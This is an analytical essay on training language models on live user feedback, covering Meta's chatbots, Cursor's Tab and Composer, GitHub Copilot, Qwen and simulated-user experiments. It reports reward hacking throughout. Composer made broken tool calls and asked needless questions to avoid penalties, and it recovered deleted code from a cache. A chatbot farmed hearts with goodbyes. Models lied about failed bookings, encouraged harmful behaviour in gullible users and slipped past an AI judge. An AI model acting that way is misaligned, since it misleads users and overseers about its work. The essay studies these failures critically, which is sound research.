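The clearest case from a live product comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To raise engagement, Meta trained reward models to predict which answers people would find engaging. For most successful versions, the reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's answers above the old one's 50% to 65% of the time. This win rate rose to 70.7% for version 12, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had given version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%. Meta now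 treats a large gap between the two models' win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

Version 12 shows a reward model failing to predict engagement, which may or may not have been good for the users.

### What a model can learn to avoid

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user copies an answer only if they like it and also bother to act, so a missing copy doesn't prove dislike. The same reasoning applies to regenerates. Leaving aside people who press the button out of curiosity,

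$$\text{regenerate rate} = P(\text{dislikes the answer}) \times P(\text{presses the button} \mid \text{dislikes it})$$

The regenerate rate can fall because answers contain fewer mistakes or because users notice fewer of them. Only the first means that the answers are better, but a model trained on the regenerate rate gets the same reward for either. It might write such long answers that people give up before finding the mistake, or sound so certain that they don't look for one.

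A model can also lower its edit rate without writing better drafts. If it drafts messages to a plumber and keeps guessing the wrong day for the visit, the user keeps correcting it. The model can reduce these edits by learning what day the user wants, or by writing "at a time that suits you". The vague version leaves no wrong day to correct, but the plumber still doesn't know when to come.

Cursor's Composer model learned to avoid penalties by not making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and Jackson and colleagues found that it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It also learned to make broken tool calls, which at the time exempted a task from any penalty. Asking is often the right thing to do, so any single question might have looked like good judgement, but the overall share of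 responses containing edits fell steeply. Meta's chatbot instead learned to seek rewards, by adding affectionate goodbyes that tended to attract heart reactions.

The same thing can happen without any change to the model's weights. Wahi reports that an automated process repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to get better ratings from an AI judge. One revision raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

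### What a product team can do to its own numbers

A team controls the interface, so it can directly change how often users regenerate the answers they dislike. Suppose users dislike 20% of answers and press the regenerate button for half of those, giving a regenerate rate of 10%. The team then moves the button into a menu, and users regenerate only a fifth of the answers they dislike. In the same month, the team switches to a cheaper model, and users dislike 25% of answers. The regenerate rate is now 25% × 20% = 5%, half what it was, although the share of disliked answers has risen by a quarter.

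A team can lower the edit rate by removing the editor from the chat window, so that users make corrections in a mail program, where the product can't log them. It can raise the acceptance rate by making acceptance the default. Say a coding tool proposes 100 changes, of which the programmer wants 30, objects to 30 and ignores 40. If the programmer has to click to accept, the acceptance rate is 30%. If the tool applies every change unless the programmer rejects it, the rate is 70%, even though the model and the changes are the same.

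None of this requires dishonesty. A designer may move the button because the screen is cluttered. If a company tests many small interface changes and keeps the ones that lower the regenerate rate, it will eventually hide the button even if nobody meant to. Randomising the tests doesn't prevent this, because hiding the button does cause fewer regenerates. A bonus tied to the rate also gives people a reason not to ask why it fell.

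### Users who rate strategically

Users can also press buttons to influence the product rather than to judge the answer. The jailbreakers who praised a model to encourage it were doing this within a single conversation. People who know that a company trains on ratings can also try to change the next version. Someone might press thumbs-down on every long answer, including the good ones, because they want shorter answers in general. Those ratings reflect the user's preference for short answers but misrepresent the quality of the good long ones.

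Han and colleagues describe the feedback on Meta's chatbot as occasionally adversarial. They tried removing the examples that would teach their reward model to dislike proper refusals with a safety classifier, but this made little difference. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

One person has very little influence over a product with millions of users, but rare signals are easier to distort. If users heart 0.1% of messages, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts. A hundred people could double that by giving ten extra hearts each. An organised group could therefore noticeably affect a small product, or one topic within a large one.

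### The case for training on live signals

Supporters of training on live signals know about these problems and still think it is worthwhile. Their first argument, made by Cursor and Meta, is that simulated users and paid annotators are imperfect substitutes for real users. A company could test this by training one model on live signals and another on simulated users or annotators' ratings, then comparing them on an outcome that neither had trained on, such as whether the finished code works.

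Meta's teams have reached different conclusions. Nie and colleagues also had access to users' reactions, including regenerates, but found them noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. They also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used those predictions only to help select training examples. They consider it an open research question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

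Supporters also point out that the data is plentiful and always fresh. Freshness does seem to matter. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' ratings up to September 2024. It picked the answer that annotators preferred 61% of the time on live chats from that month's batch, but only 50% to 51% of the time on the next three batches, which is chance level. Those ratings were paid for, however, so the result supports collecting new data often, whoever supplies it.

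The advantage of sheer volume is smaller. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable improvement followed

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. If we ignore the constants and assume $K$ isn't the limit, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. On the other hand, much the same pattern held when the researchers made the labels so noisy that a third of them changed. That helps the supporters' case, since clicks are noisy too. But this noise was random. If users consistently prefer flattery, more data will only make the reward model better at predicting that they do.

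In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training exposes cheating because real users with work to do are less forgiving, and that each attempt at reward hacking therefore becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

That last statement is true but doesn't settle much, because we don't know how often its "if" condition holds. The claim about bug reports is empirical, and it requires users to notice the fault and react in a way that the company can recognise. Cursor's own example is not encouraging, because the company says it learned through monitoring that Composer was asking questions to avoid edits. To find out how often complaints would be enough, a company could add several kinds of harmless fault to a test version and count how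 many of them users report.

### The case against

The main objection is that the reward arrives too soon. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, but a security hole may go unnoticed for a year. Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to ease as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. However, users will still judge that result on the day it is finished. A company could follow a sample of accepted work to measure how often it causes trouble later.

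Waiting longer doesn't help if users can't see the error. How often they can also has to be measured, and it surely varies by task. A programmer finds out at once that code doesn't run, but a tenant who asks about eviction law may never learn that the answer was wrong. The legal model that became less accurate also added citations and jargon, which a layperson might take for expertise.

Training on an average also gives little weight to small groups of people. Suppose a change made one conversation in 1,300 disastrous, about the rate of severe potential for false beliefs in Anthropic's data, and the rest slightly more pleasant. The average reward would probably rise, even if the person in the disastrous conversation pressed thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics involved, notes that developers have to decide whether to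 estimate an average preference, a separate one for each group or something else. Researchers can measure how common and how severe such harm is, but how much of it to accept in exchange for small benefits to everyone else is a moral question.

Finally, a company that trains on a signal loses it as an independent check. This always happens, even when the training works, but the size of the loss has to be measured.

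On balance, the case for live training is strongest where users can quickly tell whether an answer worked, as with short pieces of code, and where the company also measures quality in another way. It is weakest for personal advice, where users may be pleased with an answer without realising that it harms them.

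## What coding tools found when they trained on user behaviour

Cursor has trained two products on live signals, first its code-suggestion model, Tab, and then its coding agent, Composer. (SpaceX has since renamed Cursor Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.)

### How Tab learned when to show nothing

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor wanted its Tab model to make no suggestion when it was likely to be wrong. It trained the model itself to do this with a policy gradient method, rather than adding a separate filter as GitHub had. The method works by trial and error. The model's behaviour varies at random, and each update makes high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. Tab's heavy traffic provides many trials.

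Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. Below that, the model scores better by showing nothing. The same calculation works for any reward $a$ for an acceptance and any penalty $b$ for a rejection:

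$$ap - b(1-p) > 0 \quad \text{when} \quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

A team can therefore make the model suggest code more or less often by changing two numbers. The table compares three choices for the tool from the earlier example, which has 100 chances to make a suggestion. The programmer would accept a suggestion with a probability of 40% in half of those cases and 10% in the other half.

| Reward for acceptance | Penalty for rejection | Threshold | Suggestions shown | Suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate |
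|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | None |

Only the ratio of the two numbers affects the threshold. A ratio of 0.75 to 0.25 assumes that one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones, and Cursor can't learn from acceptance logs whether programmers would agree. To find out, it would have to measure how much an unwanted suggestion slows people down.

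Other simple rewards would work much worse. Without a penalty for rejections, the threshold would be zero and the model would make suggestions constantly. If the reward were the acceptance rate, the model would do best by showing only the few suggestions most likely to be accepted.

Even the 0.75 and 0.25 version favours easy suggestions. A closing bracket that programmers accept 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.35, while a 300-character function that they accept 25% of the time averages zero. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code. Cursor hasn't published the formula, so outsiders can't tell how well it corrects the bias.

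The model that Cursor trained this way and announced in September 2025 made fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted about as many as before.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Policy gradient methods estimate how a small change to the model would affect its average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = E\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or nothing) and $R$ is the reward for that action. The model has weights $\theta$ and chooses $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The average $E$ must be taken over the current model's actions. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, which nobody has accepted or rejected yet.

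Training on old user data can push a model's behaviour past what users want, which Jackson and colleagues give as one reason to avoid old data when training Composer. Suppose a model's suggestions are 15 to 25 lines long and programmers would prefer about 8. The shorter suggestions will do better in the logs, so training on those logs will make the model's suggestions shorter. If the team keeps using the same logs after suggestions reach 8 lines, the model may end up writing 3. New logs would show that 8 lines was about right.

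Cursor therefore has to release each new version of Tab to users before it can take the next training step. When Cursor described the method, releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's cycle is similar but longer, at about five hours. Cursor records how users respond to the current version and converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from those sessions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline.

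Jackson and colleagues don't publish Composer's reward either, though they say part of it comes from the edits the model makes. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz, also at Cursor, describe how the company judges its agent in A/B tests. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's reply for signs that they were satisfied, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfied, such as pasting in an error report.

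Cursor's tests before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' work. According to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives it a realistic task and a known solution. Such a test can stop an update that pleases users but breaks the model's ability to code.

The tests could still miss a slow decline. Suppose they can only detect drops of at least one point, and each version is 0.2 points worse than the last. Every version would pass, but after 25 of them, or about five days, the model would be five points worse. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would catch this, but Jackson and colleagues mention only a comparison with the previous version.

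In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the change is relative and users previously complained after 10% of requests, they would now complain after about 9.7%. Faster answers may explain some of that drop. Lower latency is a benefit in itself, but the other two figures closely resemble what Cursor was probably training on, so they show that the training worked as intended but not that the code got better.

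### A second team with an independent test

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) provides better evidence that users' reactions can improve code. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company had used a coding assistant. A language model labelled each of the assistant's answers according to the engineer's next message. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. The labelling model also recorded whether each complaint was fair, since engineers sometimes blamed the assistant for doing what they had asked.

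The team compared ways of training on these sessions. The baseline imitated all the answers equally. The most successful alternative pushed the model towards answers that users had approved of and away from those they had complained about, and imitated the neutral ones. This raised the score from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which runs tests on models' fixes for real bugs, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on the company's private set of tasks.

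These scores don't depend on anyone's approval, so the reactions must have contained information about whether code works. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the team reported the best version from each method. The tests also measure whether code runs correctly, and provide little evidence of whether it is secure or easy to maintain.

Answers that users complained about were still worth training on. When the team left them out of the imitation training, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%. An agent's answer can include hours of sound work and one mistake, so leaving it out also discards the sound work.

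The Qwen team worked from stored sessions, so its results don't show what happens when a company repeats the process several times a day. The team also chose not to train a reward model to imitate users, because it expected a stronger coding model to exploit the differences between that model and real users.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

When a suggestion would probably lose points, Cursor wants Tab to show nothing, which scores zero. Composer's reward also turned out to give the model two ways to avoid losing points, but Cursor hadn't intended them.

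One involved the tool calls that Composer makes to read files or run commands. A call fails if, for example, it names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so a task with a broken call could never receive a bad score. Composer learned to make broken calls on the tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. On a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing, an attempt with valid calls earns 0.6 points on average. On a task with a 20% chance, it loses 0.6 on average, and a broken call avoids that loss.

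Training made broken calls more likely even though the training data didn't include them. This probably happened because every failed attempt at a hard task made honest attempts at such tasks less likely, while nothing discouraged broken calls.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and scoring them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem. Not every failed call is the model's fault, however. Heule and Katz sort tool errors by cause and separate the model's own mistakes from outages at outside suppliers. If Cursor penalised both, Composer might learn to avoid a useful tool because its supplier had an outage.

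Even with the right label, one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the score for a long task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method for a later model. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the bad call and sees how it changes the model's choices. It then trains the model to make those choices without the hint.

Composer could also play it safe by asking a clarifying question, which scored zero because it contained no code to penalise. If a risky edit would score -0.2 on average, asking a question scores higher. That helps the user when the request is ambiguous, but the reward had no penalty for asking more questions than necessary.

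When monitoring showed that Composer was making far fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. One solution would be a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.1, the model would still ask when an edit was likely to score below -0.1, and would otherwise make the edit. Too large a penalty would bring back hasty edits. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for the two mistakes. One uses ambiguous requests, and the other uses questions that the model should answer without editing the code.

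Asking more questions could also improve the figures that Cursor published for Composer 1.5. Suppose an agent makes 80 safe edits, of which 90% persist, and 20 risky ones, of which half persist, so 82 of 100 persist overall. If it replaces six of the risky edits with questions, 79 of the remaining 94 persist, or 84%. That is a relative rise of 2.5%, slightly more than Cursor reported, and the code is no better. Users might also complain less, because they would see fewer bad edits. Nothing suggests this explains the Composer 1.5 results, but Cursor could have ruled it out by publishing the share of requests that led to an edit.

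### GitHub's unwanted comments

GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot's code completions, although it wasn't training on raw user behaviour. GitHub says the reward covered quality (valid code in the project's style), relevance to the surrounding code, and helpfulness (saving the programmer work and using modern programming interfaces). An early version of the model over-optimised for longer completions and filled them with comments, which are notes for human readers that computers ignore.

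GitHub responded by limiting comments and penalising unnecessary ones. It doesn't say how it discovered the problem or which part of the reward caused it. I can only guess at the cause, but a comment can't stop code from running and may make the code look more helpful, so adding one is a low-risk way to gain reward.

During training, Cursor's Composer 2 began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in comments, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to discourage such habits. The Qwen team trained a model to build web pages and had an AI judge score the code and screenshots. The model's code kept getting longer because length raised the score. When the judge instead operated each page in a browser, the length stayed stable.

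Rewarding users' behaviour wouldn't necessarily have prevented GitHub's problem with comments, since a harmless comment that nobody deletes adds to the retained characters. The penalty applies only to comments, so a model that is still rewarded for longer completions could add needless error checks instead. GitHub would need to monitor the length of completions as well.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

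Cursor defends live training by arguing that a model can fool a simulation more easily than it can fool a person with work to do. Some of the company's later experience supports this. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and then try tricks that earn more reward there.

To train Composer 2.5, Cursor made tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. In one task, the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor caught both with AI tools that monitor training. Live training avoids this kind of cheating because a real user who wants a new feature has no deleted copy of it for the model to recover.

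Users also notice problems that automatic graders miss. Jain says Cursor's live measurements catch code that looks correct to a grader but works badly for the developer.

But users can't expose a fault if the company ignores their reactions. Users may well have noticed that the broken tool calls got nothing done, but Cursor was discarding those examples.

Many other faults are invisible when a user first sees the code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 code changes by AI assistants in public projects. In Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping project, the coding agent Devin used a variable it had never defined, which would crash the program whenever that part ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that could have let an attacker insert commands, and the query remained for several weeks.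 A reward based on users' responses in the first hour would probably have counted both changes as successes.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked across all the projects were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as unused variables, and a manual check suggested that about one in seven was a false alarm. The assistants removed slightly more minor problems than they added. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed, which are among the hardest problems for a user to see. The study didn't compare the assistants with human programmers, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

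Cursor's claim therefore holds for faults that stop the user's work, such as code that won't run. It is much weaker for hidden bugs, security holes, and code that works now but will be hard to change later.

### Good code and code that stays

Keep Rate may not solve this problem. It assumes that bad code is eventually removed, but two research groups have followed code from AI agents for months after projects adopted it, and their results suggest that how long code survives is a poor guide to its quality.

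Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects over 13 months. By the end, 75.8% of the lines written by agents were untouched, compared with 65.6% of those written by humans. But the agents' lines were newer on average, so there had been less time for anyone to change them. After adjusting for age, project and file type, they found no significant difference. The agents' lines changed at 1.11 times the human rate (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45).

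The agents' code nevertheless seems to have been worse. Later changes corrected it at a 49% higher rate than human code (confidence interval 5% to 112%), mostly to fix bugs. An automatic scanner found 1.51 times as many serious security weaknesses per line in it as in human code. A reward based on persistence would have scored the two kinds of code about equally, because bug fixes are too rare to affect it much. Within 180 days, they had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones.

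The difference in bug fixes is less certain than the difference in security. Xia and Miller inferred each change's purpose mainly by applying rules to its description, and used a language model for unclear cases. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the same design to other data and found that the result depended on how they classified the changes, and that language models matched human readers' classifications much better than keyword rules did. The security figures don't depend on this classification, although scanners raise false alarms.

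Code also disappears for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, followed about 649,000 lines in 215 projects. Bug fixes made up only 35.6% of the changes to agents' code and 32.5% of the changes to human code. The rest included new features and adjustments to other software. Even automatic reformatting can count as a change. In an example from the study, a project receives one contribution of 10,000 lines and 99 contributions of 10 lines each. If someone reformats the large one a week later and nobody touches the others, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the contributions.

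In the same study, a file's size and recent history were better than the code itself at predicting which files with agents' code would change (0.78 against 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Persistence therefore depends heavily on where the code is. A model trained to maximise it might learn to put new code in files that nobody edits, whether or not it belongs there, or to write code so tangled that programmers are afraid to change it. Neither study examined a model trained on persistence, so this is a prediction, but a team could test it by tracking which files its model edits.

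A better reward would count only later bug fixes and security problems, and would wait long enough for them to appear. But training also needs fresh data, and in 180 days a company on Composer's schedule could release more than 800 versions of its model. The bug fixes would then be for code written by a model that had long been replaced, and training on them would risk the same overshooting as training on any other old log. The company could still use them to check whether half a year of live training had made its code better or worse.

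## What chat assistants learn from approval

Most chatbot conversations produce nothing that can be tested later, the way code can be months after a user accepts it, so a company that trains on approval has less to check the result against. Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training a chatbot on approval from real users. In it, Han and colleagues found that they could predict how many heart reactions a version of the chatbot would get, then trained new versions to get more.

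### Three versions of one chatbot

All three versions started from the same Llama 3 model, and their training differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance of a heart. That weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. In all three, a helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest combined score. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

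| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted change in hearts | | +18% | +33% |
| Actual change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

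Both predictions were too high, but within the margin of error. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Meta trained the helpfulness model on pairs of answers, so only the difference between two scores has a meaning:

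$$P(\text{annotator prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline on average. If two answers differed by that much, the annotator would prefer the baseline's about 56% of the time. With the moderate version's gap of 0.07, it would do so 52% of the time. The 16% loss is therefore real but probably less serious than it sounds.

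Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, though Meta gives no margin of error. The paper's summary therefore seems too favorable when it says hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The heart predictor tends to score refusals low, even proper ones, which may have made the model more likely to comply with bad requests.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

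People often send a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The predictor learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. But the pleasant conversation had usually caused both the goodbye and the heart, so adding a goodbye to another conversation doesn't make the user happier.

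In one of Meta's examples, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the chatbot says goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline. Some closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?", add little, but others matter. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the answer that scored higher for hearts ended with a list of resources.

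Nothing in the training directly discouraged this. Each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score answers to the prompts used for the hearts reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. That should allow a goodbye to someone who is leaving but not to someone who has just said hello.

They report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't keep repeating its goodbyes. But the moderate version had a milder form of the same habit. It said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many questions.

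The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% rise in hearts. The aggressive version added them to about 2% of messages, so even if those messages earned hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by only about 2%. The warmer tone probably explains much of the rest.

Shorter conversations could also have contributed. Meta counts hearts per prompt, so the rate can rise without any extra hearts. Suppose 1,000 conversations have ten prompts each and ten of those conversations end with a heart, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot ends conversations sooner, after eight prompts on average, the same ten hearts give a rate of 0.125%, a 25% increase. This is an extreme case, but Meta gives no figures for conversation length that would rule it out.

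### How secure the two increases are

If each version received a million prompts and the baseline earned hearts on 0.1% of them, the baseline would get 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Han and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.034 for the moderate version, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and about 4 in a billion for the aggressive one.

These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one user sends many prompts, and someone who gives one heart is more likely to give another. If users send $m$ prompts each, and the correlation between hearts from the same user is $\rho$, the variance is larger than Meta assumes by a factor of

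$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The moderate result is 2.12 standard errors from zero, and the threshold for significance is 1.96, so it loses significance if $D$ exceeds $(2.12/1.96)^2$, or about 1.17. If users send 20 prompts each, a correlation of only 0.009 is enough for that. The aggressive result is 5.87 standard errors from zero and would stay significant until $D$ reached about 9.

Suppose 1% of users give all the hearts, and each of them hearts one answer in ten. With 20 prompts per user, $D$ is about 2.9. The p-value for the moderate version rises to about 0.2, too high to be evidence of an effect, while the aggressive version's is still below 0.001. Hearts may be less concentrated among real users, and Meta may have had more than a million prompts per version. Meta could settle the matter by recalculating the errors with users as the unit. Until then, the 28% deserves more confidence than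 the 9.7%, which is not yet reliable.

### Why another Meta team held back

Nie and colleagues kept users' reactions out of the direct reward for Meta's character chatbots partly because the reactions were noisy and partly because of when users gave them. When they trained models to predict thumbs-up, they found the same problem with endings, since users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, while saying thank you or good night. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it when the final answer arrived. The predictor therefore scored long answers higher than questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible.

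Two other biases concern the conversation more than the answer. Users give thumbs ratings at different rates for romantic role-play and image requests, so a predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation. The predictor also relied too much on how satisfied the user had sounded before the answer.

But not every change in style comes from the reward. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their model from using more emojis by removing emojis from its answers before the reward model scored them. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps, apparently because the model was copying the style of earlier messages. So if a chatbot grows more effusive after training on approval, its team can't assume that approval is the cause. The hearts experiment avoids this problem because its baseline had the same training without the hearts.

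A team that writes push notifications for videos made a similar decision about clicks. It uses its reward model to choose among candidate notifications and has put off reinforcement learning. People click more when a notification contains a celebrity's name or a specific number, so training a model directly on clicks could teach it to add such details whether or not they match the video, according to *PushGen* (2025).

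### What a warmer tone can cost

A chat assistant that learns to be cheerful can also make more mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

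That experiment trained for warmth deliberately, while Meta's chatbot became warmer as a side effect, perhaps to a much smaller degree. Still, the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Meta reports no test of the heart-trained versions' factual accuracy. The helpfulness score is no substitute for such a test, since annotators may miss errors too.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

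*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to look for deception and manipulation, which Meta's experiment didn't do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and about 130,000 opening situations written by another AI model. A second model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

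| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| Help with bookings | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim success, change the subject or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
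| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The original model rarely did any of this, though it gave some bad advice on risky choices and tended to agree with users about politics. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, so lying brought the model a good rating and no immediate consequence. In another conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about taking medication from work to sell, and the trained model called it "more like a temporary loan". The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

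They then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when such users were 2% of the population, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice.

A model can learn to harm susceptible users even when they are rare, if it can recognise them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by one point but lowers everyone else's by one. If the model can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96 points, so training discourages it. If the model can tell them apart, encouraging only the 2% raises the average by 0.02 points, a tiny gain that no loss elsewhere offsets.

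The experiment's design may have helped the model find these users. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up. If the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples.

The model could identify susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers gave susceptible users a liking for red and the others a liking for blue, and the model learned to tell them apart by their favourite colour. When both kinds had identical profiles and opening messages, the model had to distinguish them during the conversation. It was less accurate then, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

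### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. These had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. But they improved the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. Training on simulated approval often left the scores unchanged, including when 2% of users were susceptible. This makes sense, because the test prompts contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

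The second method used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but no version worked in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had access to the error, and its instructions said that hiding errors was deception, but it often missed this subtler tactic.

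The judge was more accurate on conversations about personal problems, where it removed most of the harmful examples. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained. Such a filter reduces bad training data, but it also rewards any harmful behaviour the judge misses.

An AI judge's instructions can also introduce bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, another Meta team, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), trained a small Llama model on scores from AI judges. Some judges had instructions to favour values such as empathy or social harmony, and others had instructions to play the same values down. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Models trained with judges that favoured these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges that played them down.

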